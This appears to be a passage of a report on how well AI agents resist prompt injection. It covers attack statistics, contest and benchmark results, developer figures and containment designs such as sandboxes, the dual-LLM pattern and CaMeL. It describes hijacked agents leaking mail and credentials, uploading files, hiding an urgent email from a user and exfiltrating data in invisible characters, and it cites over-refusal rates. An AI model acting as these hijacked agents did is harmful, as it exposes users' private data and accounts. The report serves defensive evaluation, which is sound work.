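Attackers who learn from failure can succeed more often. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a program read what the agent had done after each failed attempt and revised the attack. GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all of the original attacks, but revised attacks succeeded in 65% of tasks. A developer therefore can't calculate the success rate within 100 attempts from the success rate for one attempt, and has to measure it.

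Attacks on many users of the same model depend on each other even more, because an attacker who finds a message that works will send it to everyone. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded, at least half worked again on the same Claude and GPT models. At a rate of 50%, 10 million messages would produce 5 million successes rather than 50,000. The true number would probably be much lower, since users' inboxes and requests differ and the competition let attackers see the conversation they were attacking. The developer might also notice and block the message. But the estimate of 50,000 is based on average attempts, and a competent attacker would send better ones.

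### When no attack succeeds

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if the true rate is 1%, the chance that 300 attacks in a row fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a successful attack can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, attacking each of 10 million users once would produce about 100,000 successes.

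The Decoder reported that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, and suggested that the model may have solved the problem in browsers. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the attack success rate in similar scenarios. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results from a different test, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

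Willison (2026) discussed an email assistant built on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. He took this as a sign that training has made attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. The rule of three supports his caution. Even if the 6,000 attempts were independent, the true success rate of attacks could be 0.05%, or 5,000 successes among 10 million users. To show that fewer than 100 of those users would be affected, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a success.

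The trials must also resemble the attacks the agent will face after release. Running one attack template 300 times mostly shows that this template doesn't work. Failures of known attacks, however many, can't establish a maximum success rate for an attack nobody has tried.

### Why lists of known attacks mislead

Many developers test against a fixed list of attacks from earlier research. Such a list is easy to run and helps them compare versions, but developers can train their models on published attacks, and attackers can write new ones. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to write attacks for that model and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks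 also worked in the three settings they weren't designed for.

A fixed list of attacks can even rank products in the wrong order. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 2.05% with Sonnet 5. After revision, the rates were 65% and 31%. A company that chose between the models using the first results would have picked GPT-5.5, which was more vulnerable to the revised attacks.

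The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They retested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The defences included warnings to the model, extra training, separate detectors, and checks meant to be hidden from attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

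Against one defence that trained a model to resist planted instructions, the attack success rate was 2% on a fixed list of attacks and 96% when attacks were not limited to that list. The lowest success rates were 71%, against a detector, and 76%, against a method that runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls. The rate against the second method rose to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

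The researchers used several kinds of automated attack, all of which repeatedly propose a text, score the result and improve on the best attempts. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them, so automated testing alone would have missed weaknesses that people found. The researchers also warn that attackers can fool the language models that many testers use as graders, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

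These figures don't predict how often a finished product will fail. The tests used research benchmarks, and the attackers had plenty of computing power and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they deliberately disregarded how much time and computing power that took. Someone deciding on a release needs to know this, because an attack that takes an expert a week threatens fewer people than one that anybody can paste into an email. The results justify distrusting a near-zero attack success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks, but they don't justify leaving out detectors, which Nasr and colleagues accept can stop some unsophisticated attacks.

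CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests as one remedy, because people keep inventing attacks that aren't on any list. Developers can also leave some tests out of training. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had professional attackers test Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had not used to train the model.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

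The automated attacker that found the resignation letter attack on Atlas is a language model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed and so makes it more likely to repeat what worked. OpenAI chose this method because a serious attack may take many steps, and its success or failure is clear only at the end.

The attacker tests drafts of an attack in a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker can then see where the agent became suspicious or returned to the user's task, and revise the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI hopes access to these records will help it find weaknesses before outsiders do.

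OpenAI says most earlier automated attackers caused simple failures, such as getting an agent to output a particular phrase or make one unwanted tool call. It says its own attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in the company's tests with human attackers. OpenAI used these discoveries to retrain the agent and strengthen other safeguards.

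All this is good evidence that the attacker finds real weaknesses, but it shows little about how many remain. OpenAI published no success rate for the attacker against either the old or the retrained version of Atlas, whether per attempt, per scenario or within a set number of attempts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the update cut successful attacks from 50% to 1% or from 50% to 45%. OpenAI also published no comparison of the agent with and without its other safeguards.

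Even a large fall in the attack success rate would need checking with a different attacker. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks one attacker finds, so the agent may learn to resist that attacker's methods in particular. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating any automated attack as the target to beat, and their human participants did better than their automated search. OpenAI has reason to keep the attacks secret, but it could publish their success rates without describing the attacks.

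### What to demand of a launch report

A reviewer should ask for:

- success rates for the product as customers will receive it, with the bare model's rates beside them
- the number of successes, attempts and scenarios behind every percentage, and measured rates within one, ten and 100 attempts
- a separate result for each harmful goal, with the rule for counting a success and whether the agent completed the action or only requested it
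- results from attackers who knew the defences and could revise their attacks, including people from outside the company, with the time and access they had
- results on attacks and scenarios that the developer did not use in training
- the share of ordinary tasks that the same version completes, with and without an attack present, and its rate of false alarms
- for any result of zero, the highest true rate that the number of trials can't rule out

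## What tests of released agents have found

The most direct published evidence about agents that people already use concerns email. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nan and colleagues attacked 63 email applications that anyone can download and connect to a mailbox. The attacker knew the victim's address and could only send email. All 63 applications leaked private mail, after about two attempts on average.

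### The 63 email applications

Before attacking finished applications, Wu and colleagues compared different kinds of attack under controlled conditions. They built email agents with four popular software frameworks and ran each agent on six models from six companies. The attacker tried to steal private mail, send phishing emails to the user's contacts, give the user a false answer, or damage the mailbox by deleting messages or filling it with drafts. They ran 480 trials of each kind of attack and counted a trial as a success only if the harm happened, for example if a private email arrived in the attacker's account.

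| Kind of attack | Share of 480 trials that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Four known templates | 4.58% to 8.13%, depending on the template |
| Emails that a language model wrote for the goal | 14.38%, or 22.50% with a hint about style |
| Three methods of automatic search, prepared in advance on other models | 5.00% to 33.13%, depending on the method |
| Email-specific attack | 73.54% (353 trials) |

The agents usually ignored the templates, which contain instructions that plainly conflict with the user's request. The email-specific attack instead gives the agent false context about the state of the mailbox, so that the harmful action looks like part of the job. The researchers read the agents' written reasoning in all 353 successful trials and found that the agent had accepted the false context as true each time. A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why it acted, but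 another test also suggests that the false context mattered. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the attack, the success rate fell to 23%.

The comparison is fair to the templates, since a real attacker would paste them in much as the researchers did, but less fair to the automatic search methods. The researchers prepared those attacks on older, smaller models and didn't refine them against the agents being tested, so a search run against the tested agent's own model might do better than 33%.

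Some models also looked safer than they were because they resisted the templates. Across all four templates, attacks succeeded in 5 of 320 trials (1.6%) against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38 of 320 (12%) against DeepSeek-V3.2. The email-specific attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 85% against DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate was therefore more than seven times Sonnet's on the templates, but only about 1.5 times on the email-specific attack.

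The 127 failures of the email-specific attack are only partly reassuring. In 76, the model doubted the false context, rejected what supposedly followed from it, refused, or asked for confirmation. In the other 51, the agent bungled the task, lacked a tool, hit a software error, or did something that didn't meet the researchers' definition of a successful attack. Some of those 51 attacks might have worked on a more competent agent.

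Wu and colleagues searched for finished applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software. They found 104 candidates and kept the 63 that they could connect to a test mailbox and get working. They ran all 63 with Gmail on each of the six models, for 378 combinations, and then ran applications on GPT-5.2 with ten mail services, for 492 combinations. They count 870 test cases in total, although the 63 combinations of Gmail with GPT-5.2 seem to appear in both sets.

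In these tests, the attacker's only goal was to obtain private information, and the researchers counted the attempts up to the first success. With Gmail, the average ranged from 1.41 attempts for DeepSeek to 2.40 for Claude. In total, 378 of 696 attempts succeeded, or about 54%, compared with 77% for the same goal in the controlled trials. Finished applications therefore seem somewhat harder to attack than agents built for a test, but the difference matters little when an attacker can send a second email.

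The sample leaves out the best-known products. All 63 applications could run on models from six companies, which excludes services such as ChatGPT that work only with their maker's own model. Most were not abandoned experiments, since fifty had both an official website or similar page and a history of published versions. The median application had 5,323 stars on GitHub, though stars indicate interest rather than the number of users. The mailboxes contained invented data, so no real user lost anything.

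In 57 of the 63 applications, the agent acts without asking the user to confirm each step. The other six ask before sensitive operations, but the researchers still counted them as hijacked, so it is unclear what an attentive user of those six could have prevented.

Most of the defences Wu and colleagues tried made little difference. Four widely downloaded spam and phishing filters flagged between 5% and 9% of the attack emails. General warnings in the agent's instructions and language models that checked the text for attacks left the attacks' success rate at around 70%. Controls on the agent's actions worked better. A defence that limits which tool calls the agent can make for each task cut the rate to 27%, and one that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked cut it to 38%.

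The researchers' own prototype checks with the mail provider whether the mailbox is in the state the email describes, then checks that the proposed action fits the user's request. It stopped the attack in all 480 trials. This is encouraging, but the prototype was designed to stop this particular attack, and attacks that use other false premises would need separate tests.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of four frameworks and 63 applications. All four framework developers and 18 of the application developers acknowledged the risk. The reports led to 16 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, but the researchers withheld the entry numbers because the flaws had not been fixed when the paper came out. The other 45 application developers may not dispute the findings, but their users have little reason to expect a fix.

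### A mail assistant under attack by 839 people

A public contest shows in more detail how defences wear attackers down. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack a simulated mail assistant, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. For each attempt, the participant wrote one email. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question, and the participant won if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a confidential figure from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced but couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

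The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of about 371,000 submissions, some 3,000 succeeded, or less than 1%. The organisers let the assistant respond even when a detector had flagged the email, so the detectors' share of the protection can be calculated. In another 21,400 cases, a detector flagged the email but the assistant would have sent exactly the message the attacker wanted. Without detectors, about 6.6% of submissions would have succeeded. The detectors stopped roughly seven in eight of these attacks.

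The figure of less than 1% is an average over all attempts, including clumsy first tries. A determined attacker can do much better, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured the share of teams that eventually beat each defence. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried beat a classifier trained to recognise attacks from their text, 32% beat a language model that judged each email, and 17% beat all the defences together. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge.

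Attacks were hard for the classifier to detect because ordinary email is also full of requests. A colleague might ask for a document to go to a client today, and many successful attacks read like that. When the researchers later tested two versions of the classifier on attacks from the main phase that had triggered the sending tool, they caught 60% and 68%. The judge, a language model, caught 99.4%, but running it on every email costs much more.

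In a second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Participants made 90,916 more submissions, and none of them beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. This is some of the better evidence that layers of imperfect defences are worth having. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which layer stopped the attacks, because they changed several at once. Participants also had to get the model to produce one specific email, which is harder than getting it to produce a misleading summary.

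After the contest, the researchers replayed its attacks, unchanged, on larger or newer models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o-mini, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. In earlier tests of agents, most of which use a few fixed templates, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques that participants had used. Without any trial and error, 18% of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. An attacker who revised the failed attacks would probably do better.

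### Two contests with many kinds of agent

Two other contests compared models on a wider range of tasks than email, including shopping, healthcare and finance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly.

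Participants could attack as the agent's user or plant instructions in something the agent would read. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was wider when the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden text, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Planted instructions may have worked more often because developers had spent years training chatbots to resist hostile users and had only recently started training them to resist instructions planted in documents. A developer who tested only what users type would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the agent was.

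Gray Swan then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all of them. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so the figures measure how well successful attacks work on other models, not how often an average attacker would succeed.

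The 2026 contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only planted instructions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% overall, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In one of the email scenarios, the attacker controlled a marketing email. The assistant, asked to check for anything urgent, marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary, so the user had no reason to look further.

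Attack success rates also varied by type of agent, from 4.8% on agents that call tools directly to 3.1% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard and 2.5% on coding agents. Some models didn't follow that order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%), and Claude Opus 4.5 was also slightly more vulnerable when it operated a screen.

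Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, which seems too strong. Their reason is that participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. Those conditions did favour the attackers, but the rates are averages over people of very different ability, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A more talented attacker with the same information would exceed the average. To keep the comparison between models fair, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which matters because staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the paper's co-authors.

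The 27.1% figure from 2025 and the 3.2% figure from 2026 can't be compared directly, because the first counts sessions and the second counts attempts. Most attacks in the 2026 contest also had to stay hidden from the user, which made them harder. Some of the eightfold fall may be real improvement, but these two figures aren't enough to tell how much.

The most useful finding for a release decision is that attacks that beat a strong model often work on weaker ones with little extra work. After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, with a few words changed each time, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios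 and against nine models.

### What developers report about their own models

The attack success rates that developers report are much lower than those in most of the outside research, and they are newer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of planted attacks. About 0.21% succeeded, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks in which a user tried to override the developer's instructions succeeded about 0.01% of the time. Such percentages count attempts in test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* pointed out about the earlier figures.

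An eighteenfold reduction is large, but the test probably overstates Astra's resistance somewhat. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. For its tests with known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also worked with Gray Swan on outside tests of Astra.

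Astra also powers OpenAI's dots, so they should do better than agents built on older models. But the 99.79% figure is for the model alone and doesn't cover a dot connected to its user's apps.

Anthropic has published attack success rates with and without safeguards, which makes the difference between a model and a product clearer. It previewed a browser extension for Claude in August 2025 and later compared the safeguards it had then with improved ones. The rates are per attack, with 100 attempts in each environment.

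| Model in the browser | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

According to 2025 figures from Anthropic, the old safeguards hardly helped, but the improved ones helped so much that Sonnet 4, an older model, did better with them than Opus 4.5 did without them. These figures are now dated, but they show that a product can have safeguards and still be poorly protected.

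Anthropic's later models are harder to attack, at least in the settings the company has tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, improved most over Opus 4.8 at resisting planted instructions when writing code, operating a computer or using a browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Results for operating a computer had been far worse not long before. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

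Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, found that single attack attempts succeeded more often against Muse Spark, Meta's own model, than against three competitors. On the AgentDojo framework, the success rates were 11.7% for Muse Spark, 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the attacks that Gray Swan had collected in 2025, the rates were 6.7% for Muse Spark and between 0.2% and 1.2% for the others.

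Meta described these tests as a baseline for the future, because most of them assumed that an attacker could exploit tools the user had connected, and its assistant did not yet work that way. That was reasonable in April, but in September the company launched its always-on Muse agent, which accesses users' accounts and messages. The April figures are for the Muse Spark model without product safeguards, so they can't replace a test of the agent, but they are a reason why such a test would be worth publishing.

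Google had published no results on planted instructions for Gemini 3 by June 2026, according to a comparison by VentureBeat, so figures have to come from outsiders, such as Meta's for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the collected attacks, they worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests real progress. However, in the Gray Swan test, where strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 63% of the time within 100 attempts, The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

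### When the user is the attacker

Agents need separate tests for jailbreaks because in these attacks the user wants the harm done. The 2024 benchmark AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and checks whether it carries them out. Developers still used it in 2026. Meta ran it on the same four models and also measured how often they refused the benchmark's harmless tasks. A separate test covered requests for help with hacking and other cyber misuse.

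| Model | Complied with harmful AgentHarm tasks | Refused harmless AgentHarm tasks | Complied with harmful cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 26.0% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2% | 16.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 8.5% |

The models that refused more harmful tasks also refused more harmless ones. Opus 4.6 refused about one harmless task in five. That rate would be very frustrating in daily use if these tasks were typical, but a benchmark of abuse presumably includes harmless tasks that look suspicious. The models also rank differently depending on the kind of abuse. Opus 4.6 complied least often on AgentHarm and most often on the cyber tasks, so a company worried about email fraud would learn little from the cyber results.

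This kind of attacker does better when it can talk to the model over several turns and adapt. Meta tested an automated attacker that could do this and found that it obtained forbidden content 44.6% of the time from Muse Spark, 37.6% from GPT-5.4, 31.7% from Opus 4.6 and 81.7% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test measured what the models would write, not what they would do with tools, but an agent that writes a fraudulent letter and has email access can also send it.

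Product safeguards had mixed effects in Meta's tests. The finished Meta AI assistant let through only 1.1% of specially crafted harmful requests that involved searching. But it let through 8.2% of a broader set of requests for help with cyber misuse, only slightly less than the 9.0% for the model alone.

The newest models appear to do better, but their developers give less detail on agents. OpenAI says Astra is safer than Sol when users ask it to help commit fraud or plan violence with tools, and that it is the company's hardest model to jailbreak so far. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over several turns, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that also screen customers' requests, so the product should be harder to abuse than the model was in the test. Anthropic tested Opus 5 for malicious use of coding and computer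 agents, for running influence campaigns on its own, and for resistance to planted instructions. Across Anthropic's tests of agents, Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 or better.

### Simple attacks, tailored attacks and why the rates don't line up

Attacks written for a specific situation succeed far more often against recent models than known templates, which fail most of the time. Wu and colleagues found that the success rate against email agents rose from between 5% and 8% with known templates to 74% with attacks written for the situation. In tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-5 resisted almost all attacks in fixed benchmarks, but more than a fifth of the attacks that people had written for a mail assistant succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested published defences.

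Even the lower rates are too high. The weakest template worked in 4.58% of trials, or about one in 22, and sending 22 emails costs nothing. Most of the agents in that study therefore could not yet resist simple attacks.

Tailored attacks also become easier to carry out once someone has found them. The first person needs skill and patience, but the next can copy the attack. The family of attacks that worked in 21 scenarios needed only small changes between them. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their attack emails, and it took about two emails to compromise the finished applications. A low success rate for template attacks is therefore a sensible minimum requirement, but it isn't enough to justify a release, because tailored attacks may later become templates.

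Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that did much better in the companies' own tests, which is a good reason to think agents have become more resistant to attacks. It is not yet known whether Astra or Opus 5 would recognize false context about a mailbox, and repeating the 480 trials on them would be an inexpensive way to find out.

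A single ranking of these rates would be misleading, because it would mostly reflect the testers' choices. They gave their attackers different goals, knowledge and numbers of tries, and only some of them switched on detectors. The same model can therefore rank almost anywhere. Against GPT-5.2, 2% of the attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote for Abdelnabi and colleagues succeeded, compared with 72.5% of the email-specific attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5% across all attempts in the 2026 contest, 45% when testers reran attacks that had already worked, and 65% for the email-specific attack. Opus 4.6's rate was 0.2% in Meta's tests and 17.8% on a graphical interface.

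Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and a ranking that recurs in several studies is more reliable still. Claude models were the hardest to hijack with planted instructions in the email study, in the 2026 contest and in tests by Meta, a competitor with no reason to favor them. They also had the best overall results in the 2025 contest. This helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. All 63 email applications still leaked private mail when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

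## Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's email, so developers also need containment, which uses ordinary software to limit what a deceived model can do. Containment can work no matter how persuasive the planted text is, because the software that enforces it doesn't take instructions from that text.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training has made failures less likely. On a Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. But the possible damage grows whenever a developer gives an agent more access. Anthropic concludes that defences inside the model aren't enough on their own.

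*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter goal of making it impossible for untrusted content, once an agent has read it, to trigger an action with harmful consequences. Familiar security measures partly achieve this, but getting closer requires restricting how the agent plans its work.

### Fewer permissions and fewer recipients

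If a developer gives a mail assistant read-only access, the mail provider will refuse any request to send email, even if an attacker tricks the assistant into making one. Permissions can also be more specific. Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents under restrictions, can let an agent read from an approved service but block it from changing anything there, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a desktop computer, has three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting.

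A list of permitted recipients mainly prevents theft and would not have stopped the resignation letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn developers not to treat email within an organisation as safe, because an attacker may want a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert.

The developer can also change the permissions for each task. The agent names the tools it needs before it reads anything, and software switches off the rest. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, more than a quarter of attacks still got past a defence of this kind, presumably because many tasks need the same tool that the attacker wants, such as the tool for sending email when the task is to answer one.

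Lists of approved internet addresses have a similar weakness, as Anthropic learned when an outsider reported a flaw in Cowork. Cowork's software let the agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to work. The attacker controlled a file in the user's folder that contained instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The software allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

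Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. It fixed the flaw by adding software that rejects any request to its service that lacks the current session's credentials. EchoLeak and the Superhuman leak had exploited the same kind of gap, so reviewers should expect it.

### A separate machine and hidden passwords

An agent that runs programs on its user's computer may be able to reach everything the user can, so developers often run it in a restricted space. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network connections a program can use. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolates the agent more thoroughly but uses more computing power. In its developer documentation, Anthropic rates the isolation of virtual machines as excellent if they are set up correctly. It says the isolation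 of ordinary containers, which share the host's operating system, depends on the setup.

In the Claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, where files last only for that session. A deceived Claude can do little damage there, but it also can't work on files on the user's computer. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine with access to the folder the user has chosen and little else on the computer, so an attack through that code should be able to damage only that folder.

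Isolating an agent in a virtual machine helps less with email. It protects the user's laptop and other customers' data, but an email agent does most of its damage through the mailbox that the user has deliberately connected. Always-on agents also keep the same machine between tasks, so if planted text gets into an agent's memory or saved files, the agent may read it again every time it starts. Anthropic lists this as a growing risk.

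Isolation also causes practical problems. At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside its virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, but the code the agent runs still executes there. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterwards but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

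Cowork also leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can't steal them from it. The virtual machine instead gets a token, a temporary credential with limited powers that can be cancelled separately.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, what looked like a routine task. The task included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Detectors had nothing suspicious to catch because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

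Hiding credentials prevents an attacker from stealing a password to use later, but the agent can still misuse the account while it is working. OpenAI's resignation letter attack didn't need the user's email password, because the agent was already signed in.

### Willison's two-model pattern

An agent is easiest to hijack when one model both reads untrusted text and controls the tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

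Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a label such as "item 1", and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model then requests a summary of item 1, and the controller passes the text to the quarantined model. The controller stores the summary as item 2, and the privileged model tells the controller to show item 2 to the user. If the email contains instructions to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads them, and it cannot delete anything.

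Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the model's answer is one of them and pass it on. An answer of "urgent" or "not urgent" may be false, but it can't contain new instructions.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text removes the protection. The summary can also deceive the user directly, for example by persuading her to copy private text into an attacker's website.

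Some newer agents divide their work among several models. This can provide similar protection if the models that read untrusted text return only structured facts. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent gives a report more weight because it came from another part of the same system. An attacker who manipulates the model reading untrusted text then gains influence over the main agent.

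### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose employers include ETH Zurich, Google and IBM, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They therefore ask what useful agents developers can build without trying to handle every task. They describe six patterns, including Willison's.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attack can still do |
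|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Planted text in the results can't reach the model. A misleading request may still select the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
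| Two models | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Corrupt whatever the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Use text that remains, such as fetched results |

The map-reduce pattern suits a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a naive design, instructions in one planted file could make the agent collect other files and send them to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, at worst the planted file is emailed to accounts with the real invoices. An attacker could achieve the same thing by sending a fake invoice.

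Planning in advance suits many email tasks. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan has two steps: read the calendar and send one email to the boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third step, but it can change the text of the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness with this pattern, since strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan must be flexible enough for requests where the assistant doesn't know the recipients at first, such as telling all regular collaborators about a holiday.

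A plan that looks harmless can still be dangerous. If an assistant has committed to finding and moving files, an attacker could get it to find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive. If the user asks it to answer an attacker's email, the plan legitimately includes searching her mail and replying to the attacker. The attacker can then use planted text to make the assistant search for private information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters.

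Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these patterns by reasoning about what an attacker could do to each of ten imagined products, rather than by measuring how often attacks succeed. If a developer builds a pattern correctly, no wording can make the agent call a tool that the software has switched off. This reasoning doesn't show how often developers will build the patterns correctly or how many customers will accept the restrictions.

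### CaMeL, step by step

The two-model pattern protects the plan but not the data that the plan uses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses this with CaMeL, a system that tracks where every piece of data came from and checks it before the agent acts. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first proposed defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

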